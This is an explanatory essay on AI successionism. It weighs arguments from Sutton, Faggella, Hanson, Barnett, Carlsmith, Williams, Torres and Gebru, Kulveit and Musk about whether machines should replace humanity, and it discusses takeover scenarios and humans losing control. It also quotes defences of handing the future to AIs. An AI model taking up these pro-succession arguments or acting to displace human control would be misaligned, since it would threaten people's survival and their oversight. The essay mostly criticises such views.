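1. No government or organisation runs humanity as a whole, and people don't agree on how the world should be run.
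2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession is inevitable, either to AI or to humans augmented by it. The first step of his argument describes the world today, and the other three are forecasts. None of them is about what would be good, and Sutton recognises this, saying that the outcome could be good or bad. Patel accepted all four steps and the conclusion but did not share Sutton's enthusiasm.

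Succession is inevitable only if the first step remains true, and people can sometimes prevent something even without a world government. Biologists cloned a sheep in 1996, and as far as anyone knows, nobody has cloned a person since. Cloning people isn't very profitable, though, so that restraint was easier than giving up AI would be.

The fourth step holds only if machines pursue power for themselves or their owners hand it to them. A reader commenting on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* cites the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, and adds that the goals could be somebody else's, so an intelligent servant is quite conceivable. Sutton's second possibility, augmented humans, may not last either. Alexander points out that for about ten years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, teams of grandmasters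 and chess programs could beat programs alone, but now the human adds nothing.

Sutton then gives different reasons for his approval. He says that people have tried to understand their own minds for thousands of years, so creating intelligence would be a great success for science and the humanities. That is a reason to admire the scientists, but not to put their creation in charge. He also asks us to take "the point of view of the universe", from which he sees four great stages: dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now producing designed beings. He thinks we should be proud of bringing about the fourth. But coming later doesn't make a stage better, just as it doesn't in biological evolution.

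Sutton thinks design is an advance over reproduction because we can have intelligent children without understanding how intelligence works, whereas we will understand the machines we design. But engineers train today's AI systems on examples and can't explain most of what happens inside them, so by Sutton's own test these systems are more like children than like designed objects. He may be right about later machines, but then we should wait until we have built them before feeling proud.

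Sutton also told Patel that he finds the present state of the world "pretty bad", which makes him open to change. Patel replied that a Russian in the 1900s might have had good reasons to want the tsar gone, but should still have asked what kind of change was being proposed before supporting it. Sutton agreed that we should try to make the future good, but warned against entitlement, the feeling that things must always go our way because we were here first. That warning is reasonable if somebody wants to dictate what art people make in a thousand years, but wanting not to be killed hardly counts as entitlement.

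### The worthy successor

In the podcast series that includes *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the "Successor"*, Daniel Faggella asks researchers how to define and create a worthy successor, meaning an AI so capable and valuable that we would prefer it to determine the future of life. He has two main criteria. The AI must be conscious, because otherwise it might build Bostrom's empty Disneyland, a technologically advanced world with no one there to benefit. It must also be capable of autopoiesis, or self-creation, because Faggella wants life to go on developing new abilities and new kinds of value, and an AI without this capacity might stay in the same blissful state forever.

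In its original sense, autopoiesis is an easy test to pass. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the word in the early 1970s for the way a living cell keeps producing its own parts. Every bacterium does this, and the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System*, describes an AI that would meet a minimal version of the test. Faggella means something much more open-ended, a process that keeps producing new abilities. But an arms race can also produce new abilities indefinitely, so he needs to say which ones are worth having.

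Faggella's answer is "potentia", Spinoza's Latin word for power, which he uses for the whole range of abilities that living things can have. The blogger at No Set Gauge, in *Alignment and succession*, compares this with attempts by people in technology to treat complexity or entropy as what really matters. The best possible universe would then be random noise, on one standard definition of complexity, or a cloud of gas if the measure is entropy. The blogger thinks Faggella avoids such results only by choosing a word too vague to imply any particular best universe.

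The blogger also imagines meeting a "forest successionist", who asks what you like about forests and then offers plastic trees and drones that provide more of it. One unimpressed reader described a better forest, with trees as big as redwoods that grow handholds, glowing mushrooms to see by at night, and no ticks. That forest sounds better because the reader designed it around things that forest lovers already like. If we judge a successor the same way, we judge it by what we value, including happiness and love. The blogger reports that Faggella considers these nothing compared with what is ultimately possible, which leaves Faggella little with which to persuade us that it would be better.

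Vaccari's *Why Should We Become Posthuman?* (2019) questions a similar claim, that we should become posthuman because posthumans would be better off. *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*, an essay in The Intrinsic Perspective, argues that our moral judgements become less reliable as beings become less like us. It is hard to say, for example, what murder would mean to a mind that can make unlimited copies of itself. The essay concludes that we should keep the future recognisably human. Uncertainty alone doesn't justify that conclusion, because strange beings might also have wonderful lives, but it is a good reason not to make an irreversible bet that they will.

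A second reader of *Alignment and succession* interprets Faggella more gently. On this reading, he wants life to become richer in a way that respects individual humans, and he questions whether people must stay in charge but doesn't assume that AIs will take over. Someone could hold all these views and still oppose replacing anyone.

### Children, corporations and distant descendants

Sutton told Patel that we can choose to see AIs as our offspring and celebrate their achievements, or to see them as strangers and be horrified. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten tests the idea by asking whether you would care about the future of a child you had adopted, and then of one you had built from electronic parts. Most people would love an adopted child, so DNA can't be essential. If a family built a conscious robot and brought it up, they might reasonably love it too. But a family loves an adopted child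 because of the years they spend together. Nobody has that kind of relationship with a superintelligence that a company trains in a data centre, and we can't create one just by deciding to call the machine our child.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wrote a widely discussed post in 2018 on when an AI that doesn't share human preferences might still be morally valuable. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* quotes his observation that many people think we should be happy for our AI descendants. He thought they felt this because they compared AIs to children, when comparing them to corporations would be just as accurate. In his view, we can imagine an automated soft-drinks company pursuing a strange version of profit across the galaxy as easily as we can imagine our automated children making strange art there.

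Christiano also distinguished whether an AI can suffer or flourish from whether it wants good things, two questions that successionists often treat as one. Patel's example was the Nazis. They were conscious, and it would have been wrong to torture them, but they should not have controlled the future.

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who defends unaligned AIs, suspects that Christiano's side relies on a stereotype. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he says that people tend to imagine a paperclip maximiser, or a mind with random preferences, and so conclude that a future run by such AIs would be nearly worthless. Those aren't the only possibilities. But many humans with ordinary preferences have ruled badly, and a machine with similar preferences could too.

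Robin Hanson thinks people who fear AI are mostly afraid of the future. In essays from 2023, he argued that our descendants will become very different from us whether or not they are machines. Our own values would have shocked most people a few centuries ago, and change is speeding up. AIs would inherit a great deal from us because they grow out of our culture. If we would accept human descendants replacing our values with strange ones in 10,000 years, Hanson sees little reason to object when machines do the same sooner. One reader of *Alignment and succession* agrees, and feels no more attachment to humans 10,000 years from now than to an AI civilisation then. Another asks whether this reader would toss a coin to choose between having a baby and having a robot.

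Hanson is probably right that our distant descendants will seem strange to us, but they can be strange to different degrees. English will have changed enormously in a thousand years, yet we can still prefer that people speak some descendant of it rather than make meaningless noise. How the change happens matters too. Human values drift as each generation brings up the next, argues with it and then dies at about the usual age. A sudden handover to machines would involve none of this, so people can object to it without wanting to freeze the world's values as they are now.

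Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, took Hanson's challenge seriously in a series of essays in 2024. He pointed out that some AI safety arguments also apply to humans. If a superintelligence with slightly wrong values would ruin the future, then giving your neighbour control of one might ruin it too, because no two people want exactly the same things. So asking whether the being in charge is human isn't enough. But Carlsmith thought that conduct mattered as well as values. People with very different values manage to live together by not killing one another or taking one another's property, and we can ask the same of machines. An AI that killed us would clearly wrong us, even if it went on to write beautiful poetry.

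### Is it speciesist to object?

The philosopher Peter Singer popularised the charge of speciesism that Page made against Musk. He argued that we should give equal weight to similar interests whoever has them, so that a pig's pain counts as much as an equal human pain. According to *Science and Speciesism*, only a minority of ethicists explicitly defend favouring our own species. In *A reflection on the posts I have written*, Barnett applies the principle to AIs. He thinks they will probably matter morally, and that anyone who wants to treat them as property should give a reason other than that they aren't human.

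Even if all this is true, it doesn't support replacing humanity. If species is like race, then replacing humans with happier AIs is like replacing one race with a happier one, and nobody thinks opposing racism requires that. Alexander makes a similar point. He imagines that an alien fleet is coming to kill us and take the Earth's resources, and that we might be able to stop it. The aliens are more advanced than we are, and presumably conscious. He guesses that even Larry Page would side with the humans, and says it would be very odd to call a Native American racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe out Native Americans.

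The example shows that we may defend ourselves, but not that we may prefer a human future when nobody is attacking. That preference needs something like the argument Bernard Williams gave in "The Human Prejudice", published posthumously in 2006. Williams held that nothing is important to the universe, including humans, but that humans matter to us, and he thought that was enough. If you see a stranger's child and a stranger's dog in a burning house and go for the child, "it's a human being" is a good enough reason, and you don't need to compare the child's abilities with the dog's. By contrast, a racist who helps only white people usually can't give "he's white" as his whole reason, and tends to add false claims about other people.

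*A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016) defends Williams against Savulescu, who thinks Williams underestimates how much favoring humans resembles racism and ignores how arbitrary species membership is. Savulescu has a point, because some racists make no claims about ability and just say they are loyal to their own. But we don't object to every kind of loyalty. Parents may spend more on their own children than on other people's, though they aren't allowed to steal from other people's children to do it. Loyalty to humans could have similar limits. It might allow us to go on having children and living on our own planet, but not to torture machines that can feel pain.

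*It's OK to be biased towards humans* argues that people often hide their loyalty to humans behind weaker arguments. Artists, for example, complain that AI doesn't truly learn from pictures as a person would, or that companies trained it on pictures they had no right to use. Future systems may have neither fault, and the paper argues that artists would probably still be unhappy about losing their work. Opponents of succession make the same mistake if they rely entirely on the claim that machines can't be conscious.

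Williams ended with his own thought experiment about aliens, who are benevolent, fair-minded and much better informed than we are. They conclude that our prejudices are incurable and that things will never improve in this part of the universe until somebody removes us. His final question is "Which side are you on?" Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011) puts that question to people facing a malevolent invasion, who can answer it fairly easily. Williams thought that strict impartialists might have to agree with his aliens, and that if they hesitated, they couldn't be sure their hesitation wasn't just another prejudice.

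His argument works well against Sutton, who explicitly takes the universe's point of view, but less well against Shiller. The teaching notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* point out that someone can deny that humans are more important than other beings while speaking from an entirely human point of view. Shiller's case requires only that humans care about well-being regardless of whose it is, not that the universe cares about anything.

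### Who agreed to it?

Sutton told Patel that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people", and called this a very important point. This principle is difficult to reconcile with the way companies are developing AI, because if a few of them build a superintelligence that takes over, everyone else gets a successor without being asked. Sutton also remarked, correctly, that most people already have no influence over who controls atomic bombs, but people usually regard that lack of influence as a problem.

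Doctors need consent even for a fairly safe experiment on one patient, so an experiment that might end the human species seems to need more. A defender could reply that nobody voted on the steam engine, and that parents don't ask the neighbours before having a baby, but the birth of a baby doesn't put the neighbours' lives at stake.

Replacement could be voluntary in principle. One reader of *Alignment and succession* imagines someone in the future who finds a descendant of today's chatbots so compassionate and intelligent that he prefers to make it his heir instead of having children. He violates nobody's rights. But humanity would die out only if nearly everyone made the same choice. If 1 per cent of 8 billion people kept having children, and their numbers grew by 1 per cent a year, the population would return to 8 billion in about 460 years.

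The same reader notes, however, that humans could lose their power gradually without anyone violating property rights. If AIs earned more than people and could outbid them for land and energy, people might become too poor to raise families, even though each sale was voluntary. So replacement would be voluntary only if people were free to have children and also had a secure share of what children require.

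The blogger at No Set Gauge argues more bluntly that people may protect themselves and their descendants without proving that this is best for the universe. The reader answers that AI companies could say the same about their products, and AIs about the whole universe. This is a fair objection to unlimited self-assertion, but it is much weaker if everyone has to respect the same limits, as Carlsmith proposes, because then neither humans nor machines may take what the other already has.

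Humans could also give up control without disappearing. *Alignment and succession* distinguishes two kinds of successionism, one about who controls the future and the other about who is there to experience it. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues for handing most high-stakes decisions to AIs that reflect on morality and change their values as a result, but only once they are aligned, coherent and well tested. A wise AI might well make better decisions than most governments, but an AI whose values keep changing might eventually decide that humans should disappear.

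Alexander thinks that creating a successor we could be proud of would take the same work we would need to do before trusting it to decide humanity's fate. If we did that work and the AI then told us to step aside, we could listen to its reasons and still refuse, as long as we hadn't already given it the power to overrule us.

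## How critics explain the belief

Moravec, de Garis and Page all looked forward to machine successors before Shiller published his moral argument in 2017, so they must have had other reasons. Critics have traced the belief to eugenics, religion, and the troubled consciences of people who build AI. These explanations cannot show that the belief is false, because people sometimes believe true things for bad reasons. But if people would hold the belief however weak the arguments for it were, the number of clever people who hold it is poor evidence that it is true.

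### The TESCREAL bundle

In April 2024, Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres published a paper in the journal *First Monday* on why so many companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do almost any intellectual task. They argue that the values behind this goal come from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, according to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, the paper's page at Gebru's research institute, DAIR.

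TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism (belief in a coming singularity), cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism here mostly means Ben Goertzel's 2010 version, in which sentient AIs and uploaded minds spread through space and re-engineer it. Rationalists are a community, centered on the forum LessWrong, that tries to improve human reasoning. Longtermists think our effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

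In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary with the same title as the paper, Jaiswal (2025) explains that Gebru and Torres divide eugenics into two waves. Francis Galton began the first, whose followers wanted "fit" people to have more children and "unfit" people fewer. The second began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering seemed to offer a way to improve people within a single generation. Gebru and Torres regard the seven ideologies as examples of the second wave.

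The critics have strong evidence that these movements share founders. Goertzel popularised the term "artificial general intelligence", which Shane Legg of DeepMind had suggested to him, and co-edited the first book on it. He was also a cosmist and took part in the extropians' discussions. Yudkowsky and Bostrom were active extropians before Yudkowsky founded LessWrong and Bostrom became a leading longtermist.

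The evidence about money is harder to interpret because the supporters didn't all pay for the same thing. Jaiswal's list of wealthy supporters includes Musk, Thiel, Altman, Andreessen, Buterin and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and according to the summary, the whole group has contributed tens of billions of dollars. Buterin was a top donor to Yudkowsky's institute, according to Globaia's digest of the paper, and that institute now wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Andreessen invests in companies that want to build AI faster. The combined total is evidence that rich people in technology care about AI, but it shows very little about what they want from it.

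As evidence of the link with eugenics, Gebru and Torres first cite Julian Huxley, who supported both eugenics and transhumanism. They also cite messages from 1996 on the extropians' email list. In one, Bostrom claimed that black people are less intelligent than white people, and he apologised for it in 2023. Other members worried that the media would call transhumanists neo-Nazis.

Bostrom's 2002 paper on threats to humanity's future also lists "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intelligent people will have more children until the species becomes less intelligent, but Bostrom added that this would happen far too slowly to matter. A better example is a scoring system that the Centre for Effective Altruism tested for judging how valuable people were to its cause. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, reported that people with an average IQ of 100 would lose points and only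 those above 120 could gain them. People who worked on AI scored highest, while those who worked on poverty or the climate scored low.

These examples show that some people in the movement ranked human beings by intelligence and that a few held racist views, but not that the idea of machine successors came from eugenics. Butler published his letter in June 1863, two years before Galton's first article on breeding talented people. Both men were responding to Darwin, which suggests that the two ideas had a common source.

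### Opponents in one bundle

The most common objection to the acronym TESCREAL is that it groups opponents together. Yudkowsky wants an indefinite pause in AI research, while Andreessen thinks delay kills people. Ozy Brennan, who makes this objection in Asterisk, grants that the two men share several assumptions. Both think that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that intelligent descendants of humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose quarrels would look minor to a medieval peasant because both parties believe in elections and free speech.

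In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (2023), Torres traces AI's boosters and doomers to common origins, and DAIR quotes Torres as saying that effective altruists and effective accelerationists have "more or less identical" visions of the future. This is largely true of the distant future. But people who want the same future may disagree about whether the way there is too dangerous, and if they do, that disagreement matters more than the shared goal. The shared history explains why Page and Yudkowsky discuss AI in similar terms, but not why Page welcomes digital successors and Yudkowsky wants to stop them.

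Brennan also complains that Torres treats everyone who believes one part of the bundle as if they believed the rest. An effective altruist may worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman, and many people who work on AI have never heard of any of these ideologies. Gebru and Torres accept that not everyone who works towards AGI holds them, but say that the ideologies drive the race anyway. This is possible, since a few founders can decide what thousands of employees build. But Google, for example, had commercial reasons to buy DeepMind whatever Page thought about evolution, so the claim would be easier to test if Gebru and Torres said what the companies would have done differently without the ideologies.

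In a post on 5 October 2026, Torres defined TESCREAL more loosely, as "just a name for the dominant, orthodox Silicon Valley worldview". This makes it harder to object that somebody doesn't fit the bundle, but it also weakens the explanation, because it is almost trivially true that Silicon Valley's dominant worldview influences what Silicon Valley builds. The definition doesn't explain how that worldview became dominant.

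A different objection is that an idea's origins don't refute it. Galton developed the statistical idea of correlation while studying heredity, and researchers who test cancer drugs rightly still use it. Gebru and Torres reply that the discriminatory attitudes persist, so their criticism is not only about origins. They point to the obsession with IQ and to people in the movement who cite Charles Murray, a political scientist known for his claims about race and intelligence.

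This reply works for some versions of the belief but not others. Faggella hopes for a being that is "above man as man is above rodents". The comparison with eugenics is fair if someone ranks all beings on one scale and thinks those at the top should decide what happens to the rest, because eugenicists reasoned about people in much the same way. Shiller's argument doesn't depend on such a scale, because he cares about how well lives go, and an unintelligent being could have a very happy life. Altman's case for merging doesn't depend on one either.

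Gebru and Torres also argue that nobody can make a system safe if it is built for every possible task, because nobody can write a complete set of tests for it or say where people shouldn't use it. Engineers can test a spam filter because they know what it is for. Gebru and Torres therefore recommend building systems with well-defined purposes. This argument doesn't depend on their history of eugenics.

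### Is transformation a kind of extinction?

In an October 2026 article, Torres complains that journalists who write about "AI successionism" give the false impression that successionists are the only people in Silicon Valley who want to see humanity replaced. According to Torres, the more common plan is first to create or become a posthuman species and then to let it replace ours. Torres calls everyone who supports both steps a pro-extinctionist, and expects growing public arguments between those who want transformed humans to take over and those who want separate machines to do so.

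Palaeontologists distinguish two ways for a species to end. It can die out and leave no descendants, as the dodo did. It can also undergo pseudoextinction, in which it changes so much over time that scientists give its descendants a new name. *Homo sapiens* would end in this second way if every human chose to become posthuman. Nobody would have died, provided that the transformed people were the same people as before, which is doubtful for uploads.

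But some people would refuse to merge. Humanity would not go extinct in the ordinary sense if they could go on living and having children. It would if posthumans took the land and energy these people needed until they died out, even though the posthumans were once human themselves. The word "merge" doesn't specify which would happen, so Torres is right to press the question.

Torres thinks that people who refused to become posthuman wouldn't last long. Neanderthals are a precedent. They disappeared within a few thousand years of our ancestors' arrival in Europe, although the two groups had children together and many people still carry some Neanderthal DNA. But Neanderthals had no courts or property rights to protect them. Posthumans might also remember having been human, and have parents or friends who refused, which could make them kinder to us than we have been to other species, at least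 for the first few generations.

Torres is less convincing about who counts as a pro-extinctionist. Torres includes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote that digital human minds "might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations" but also carry risks. Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say in public that our species should die out, but infers that extinction would follow from what posthumans would be likely to do. Amodei could expect that result without wanting it, and may not even expect it. People can favour cars without favouring road deaths, though they should take the deaths into account.

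Yudkowsky is a better example. Torres quotes him wondering whether humans might be "kind of too sad in some ways" to keep around, and says he likened keeping biological humans in a posthuman world to deliberately having a disabled child. Someone who says that has at least considered, on ethical grounds, whether our species should end. Separate terms for his view and Sutton's are still useful, because under Yudkowsky's view people alive now could hope to be among the transformed humans.

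### Salvation by computer

Gebru and Torres also say that the seven ideologies have an eschatology, a doctrine about the end of the world and the final fate of humanity. The religion scholar Robert Geraci had made a more detailed comparison in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), between ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses and popular books by Moravec, Kurzweil and de Garis. The ancient writers felt like strangers in a corrupt world. They expected God to end it soon, create a perfect one, and give the faithful new bodies fit to live there. Geraci found the same pattern in the modern books, where the ageing body takes the place of the corrupt world, the singularity ends the old order, and an uploaded mind gets a body that never decays.

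Others have since made similar comparisons. In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) describes a dream of technology freeing the mind from the mortal body, which is found in Moravec and Kurzweil and repeated by their successors. On the Vox podcast The Gray Area, Sigal Samuel and host Sean Illing discussed how successionists borrow old religious ideas about salvation and transcendence.

The comparison helps explain why these writers care so much about death. Fedorov and Tipler both promised universal resurrection, and Kurzweil has kept boxes of his late father's papers in the hope that an AI could re-create him. Forecasts about computer hardware don't require any belief in resurrection. Some of the influence was direct, as when Tipler drew on Teilhard de Chardin.

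In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science writer Adam Becker describes an "ideology of technological salvation". He argues that it appeals to billionaires because it turns every problem into one that technology can solve, makes them money, and promises to free them from ordinary limits, including death. His best evidence is Musk's plan for a colony on Mars in case disaster strikes Earth. Becker points out that even after the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, Earth was a far better place to live than Mars, so a shelter on Earth would be a better refuge. People who keep a plan after learning that it serves its stated purpose badly probably have another motive.

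This reasoning works less well for AI. Engineers have built machines that do more and more of what only people could once do, so someone can expect superintelligence on the basis of that progress alone. There is much less evidence for the further promises of immortality and resurrection, so a religious explanation is more useful there.

Critics also use the comparison with religion as a label. A warning can resemble a religious story without being derived from it, and physicists were right to warn that nuclear war could end civilisation, though their warnings sounded apocalyptic. Torres calls TESCREALism a secular religion that atheists invented because they missed the hope that religion offers. Brennan answers that atheists have looked for meaning in improving the world since at least the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933, and that if this makes a community a religion, then religion is fine.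 That is a good answer to a very broad definition of religion, but it doesn't address the hope of living for ever, which most humanists don't share.

If the belief were a substitute for religion, we would expect religious people to have little use for it. But members of the Mormon Transhumanist Association, founded in 2006, combine the belief with religion. Many believers in the singularity are atheists, but so are many scientists and programmers who don't believe in it.

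The comparison also fits the merge much better than it fits successionism. People who expect to upload their minds hope to be saved, but nobody is saved if humanity bows out, as Moravec advised, or in the future Land describes. The nearest religious figure may be John the Baptist, who said of the greater figure he announced, "He must increase, but I must decrease." That idea is quite close to Musk's description of humanity as a bootloader for machine intelligence, but it doesn't promise eternal life, so the fear of death can't be the whole explanation.

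Torres has a practical reason for calling the belief religious: people who expect paradise might think any means of reaching it are justified. Brennan replies that in practice most of them stop before an argument leads them to do something monstrous. They call this "getting off the crazy train", and become uncomfortable when someone asks why they got off at one stop rather than another. This is reassuring about most people, but less so about a founder who follows the argument further than the others do.

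### The builder's conscience

The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit offers a psychological explanation in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025). He treats ideas as memes, which spread or disappear partly according to how well they suit the people who hear them, whether or not they are true. An idea spreads more easily if it relieves cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs.

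Kulveit thinks that people who build AI have plenty of this discomfort. They are working to make AI more powerful, even though most of them know the argument that it could kill everyone, and they want to think of themselves as good. Other tensions affect people outside the industry too. It is sad to think that machines may make our achievements pointless, and extinction is frightening. People also want to be on the winning side of history, and they have learned from several centuries of experience that new technology usually makes life better.

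Kulveit argues that successionism appeals to the people building AI because it lets them see themselves as heroes on the right side of history and promises a good future. Kulveit adds that people can assemble it from ideas already in circulation, such as contempt for human cruelty, opposition to speciesism, Moravec's description of machines as humanity's children, and the belief that progress is inevitable. Chatbots that claim to be conscious may also help to spread it by persuading users to feel protective towards them.

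He doesn't claim that successionism is the usual way to relieve the discomfort. People building AI can also say that it is better if the good guys build it first, or that the risk is small. Those answers are probably more profitable, because a company would be foolish to tell customers that its product ought to replace them. Becker's point about profit therefore explains enthusiasm for AI better than it explains enthusiasm for human extinction.

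Kulveit's theory predicts that the pressure will be stronger the closer people are to building AGI, both in time and through the people they know. A simple survey couldn't confirm this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 per cent of computer science students and 15 per cent of people at AI companies were successionists. Working on AI might have changed their minds, or people who already liked the idea might have been more likely to apply. To tell which, researchers would need to question the same people before and after they joined. If 15 per cent of recruits already held the view on their first day, the discomfort of the job would not explain the difference. If the figure rose from 5 to 15 per cent after they joined, mostly among those who thought the work dangerous, and fell again among those who left, that would be good evidence for the theory.

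The public cases give mixed support to Kulveit's theory. Musk's fits it. He hoped in 2014 that humanity wasn't a bootloader, founded his own AI company in 2023, and by October 2026 was describing what success for a bootloader would look like. Yudkowsky's doesn't fit, because working on AI full-time led him to give up his early enthusiasm. Moravec came to the idea when his robots could barely cross a room, so he is unlikely to have been frightened of what he was building. The theory could still explain why the idea spread later, even if it doesn't explain how Moravec arrived at it.

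Psychologists also disagree about how dissonance works. In 2024 researchers at 39 laboratories repeated a standard experiment in which students write an essay against their own opinion. The students moved towards the view they had argued for. According to the theory, freely choosing to do something should produce more dissonance, but students reminded that they could refuse moved no further than the others. This matters for Kulveit's explanation, since AI engineers choose their jobs.

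Readers of the post raised other problems. One thinks most successionists have never felt the fear they are supposed to be escaping, because they assumed from the start that progress is good. Another, who favours powerful AI partly because it might outlive us if we destroyed ourselves, says he doesn't work in AI and so lacks the temptation. Kulveit could answer that the other tensions he describes affect everybody, but including more tensions leaves fewer people who could count as evidence against his theory.

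The AI researcher Richard Ngo objects that one could write much the same post about people who fear AI. According to one commenter, the economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that believers in AI risk enjoy feeling that they have a secret and important insight. Another reader wonders whether expecting almost certain doom is a comfort, since nobody would then be at fault for failing to prevent it. Ngo also thinks it is bad manners to explain why opponents believe something before answering their arguments.

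Kulveit admits that he has similar worries about the belief in doom. He defends singling out successionism by arguing that it doesn't help anyone predict or make anything and that almost no philosophers endorse the forms he discusses, so something other than good arguments must be spreading it. The lack of support among philosophers is some evidence for this, though the philosopher Shiller carefully defends a milder form. In an appendix, Kulveit also gives arguments against the belief itself, such as that most people want their children to inherit the future. These arguments don't depend on the psychology of the people who hold the belief.

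Kulveit also hopes that people who understand how successionism spreads will find it easier to resist. Researchers could test this by showing his post to half of a group of successionists and asking all of them about their views a month later. But Kulveit says that explaining how an ideology spreads tends to weaken it, almost whatever the ideology is. If so, the readers would probably become less confident even if successionism were true.

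## Who holds the view in 2025 and 2026

The clearest successionists don't run AI companies, and the men who run or fund those companies mostly say something milder. If Kulveit is right, though, the people closest to building AGI should be the most tempted by successionism. Several of them have talked publicly about humanity's future since 2024, Musk more than anyone.

### What Musk expects

Musk's forecast has barely changed in that time. At a Milken Institute conference in 2024 he said that biological intelligence would eventually make up less than 1 per cent of all intelligence, the Dukakis Institute reports. His bootloader post of 2 April 2025, which Arena reprints, begins "As I mentioned several years ago" and doesn't indicate whether he minds. Five days later The Federalist's *Why Transhumanists Like Elon Musk Can Never Be Conservative* (2025) called the post well-meaning but at odds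 with conservative culture. That seems unfair, because a conservative can predict something without approving of it.

When Elon Musk presented his chatbot Grok 4 in July 2025, he said AI would "most likely" be good for mankind, but that even if it wasn't, he would at least like to be alive to see it (Fortune, 2025). In 2026 he wrote that AI bots would be "more human than human", shortly after agreeing with a post that predicted people would come to see human writing as slop. *The billionaires who think humanity is just a warm-up act* (oligarchwatch) sets this beside the bootloader post. All of these are forecasts, though he sounds more cheerful about them than he did in 2014.

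In July 2026 Elon Musk told Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of *The Economist*, that he expected AI to surpass the combined intelligence of all humans within about five years and humans to lose meaningful control within ten, according to Teslarati, a news site that follows his companies. "It's hard to imagine that the chimpanzee would be in charge," he said. He put the chance of AI contributing to human extinction at 10 to 20 per cent, and said he sometimes went from exhilaration to terror within a day.

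With 8 billion people alive, a 10 to 20 per cent chance of extinction means an expected 800 million to 1.6 billion deaths. Musk still concluded that it was better to keep building AI and hope for the best, because nobody can realistically stop it. He explained this further in a podcast interview with Isaacson on 20 October 2026. In Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese translation of excerpts, he says that no individual can halt the race, so he could either watch or take part, and taking part might let him steer AI in a better direction.

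That is a good reason to take part if his company makes AI safer. But xAI also gives the other companies one more rival. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, says that xAI's former safety team has left, and that Musk dismissed safety teams as a way to reassure outsiders and said safety was everyone's job. If Musk joined the race to make it safer, we would expect him to try harder to keep a safety team.

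### Why the machines might keep us

Musk thinks humans may survive because the machines will find them interesting. He set out the argument in February 2026 in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe. It runs roughly like this:

1. xAI's mission is to understand the universe, and Grok should share that aim.
2. Nobody can understand the universe without existing, so Grok will want intelligence to survive and spread.
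3. A curious mind will want to see what becomes of humanity, and it can't if humanity is gone.
4. Killing everyone would free only enough material for a tiny number of extra robots, much like the ones that already exist.
5. So Grok will keep humans and help them expand.

Musk said these were probabilities, not certainties, and that trying was better than not trying. Patel objected that humans also want to understand the universe, yet they haven't helped chimpanzees expand. Musk answered that we could have exterminated the chimpanzees but chose to give them protected zones. But the chimpanzee population has fallen from perhaps a million in 1900 to probably fewer than 300,000 now, largely because people hunted them and cleared their forests, and the scientists who found chimpanzees fascinating didn't decide how the land was used.

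Patel also doubted that humans are the most interesting thing an AI could make out of the same atoms. Musk replied that we are more interesting than rocks, and that a curious mind would want variety as well as large numbers. But a mind that loved variety might prefer to breed a thousand new species from us and leave none of us as we are. Curiosity also doesn't imply kindness, since an entomologist can be fascinated by the beetles he has pinned to a board.

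The argument that machines would lose little by leaving us the Earth is better. Once they had spread through the solar system, they could easily spare it, as Shiller's artificial beings could. But they will start on Earth, when its land and power stations are nearly all they have. Musk spent much of the interview explaining how hard it is to find enough electricity on Earth for data centres.

Musk also wants Grok to seek the truth rigorously, because nobody can discover new physics by believing false things. Patel pointed out that some Nazi and Soviet scientists were excellent physicists and nobody would have wanted them to gain power. Musk replied that people who can't escape a bad system will do their physics inside it, citing the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun, who got into trouble with the Nazis for saying he only wanted to go to the Moon. Von Braun nevertheless kept developing the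 V-2 missile, and his concern for getting rockets right did nothing to protect the thousands of concentration camp prisoners who died building it.

By October Musk was also worried about the stories AIs learn from. He told Isaacson that if too many of them show intelligent machines destroying humanity, a superintelligence might absorb that attitude, so engineers should give it more hopeful ones. The CCRU would have called this hyperstition. The concern is plausible, since language models do learn from stories, but an AI trained only on hopeful ones could still have goals that conflict with ours.

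### Is Musk a successionist?

Many people decided that Musk was a successionist after his post of 5 October 2026, in which he called spreading superintelligence to the stars a success for a bootloader. Torres quotes Dean Ball of OpenAI, who wrote that Musk had claimed we were building a successor species and had also suggested that AI models matter morally. Mother Jones took the post to mean that humanity would fulfil its purpose by building an AI that "tramples us all". xAI did not immediately respond when the magazine asked whether successionism was company policy. The post doesn't mention trampling, and Musk's interviews are better evidence of what he wants.

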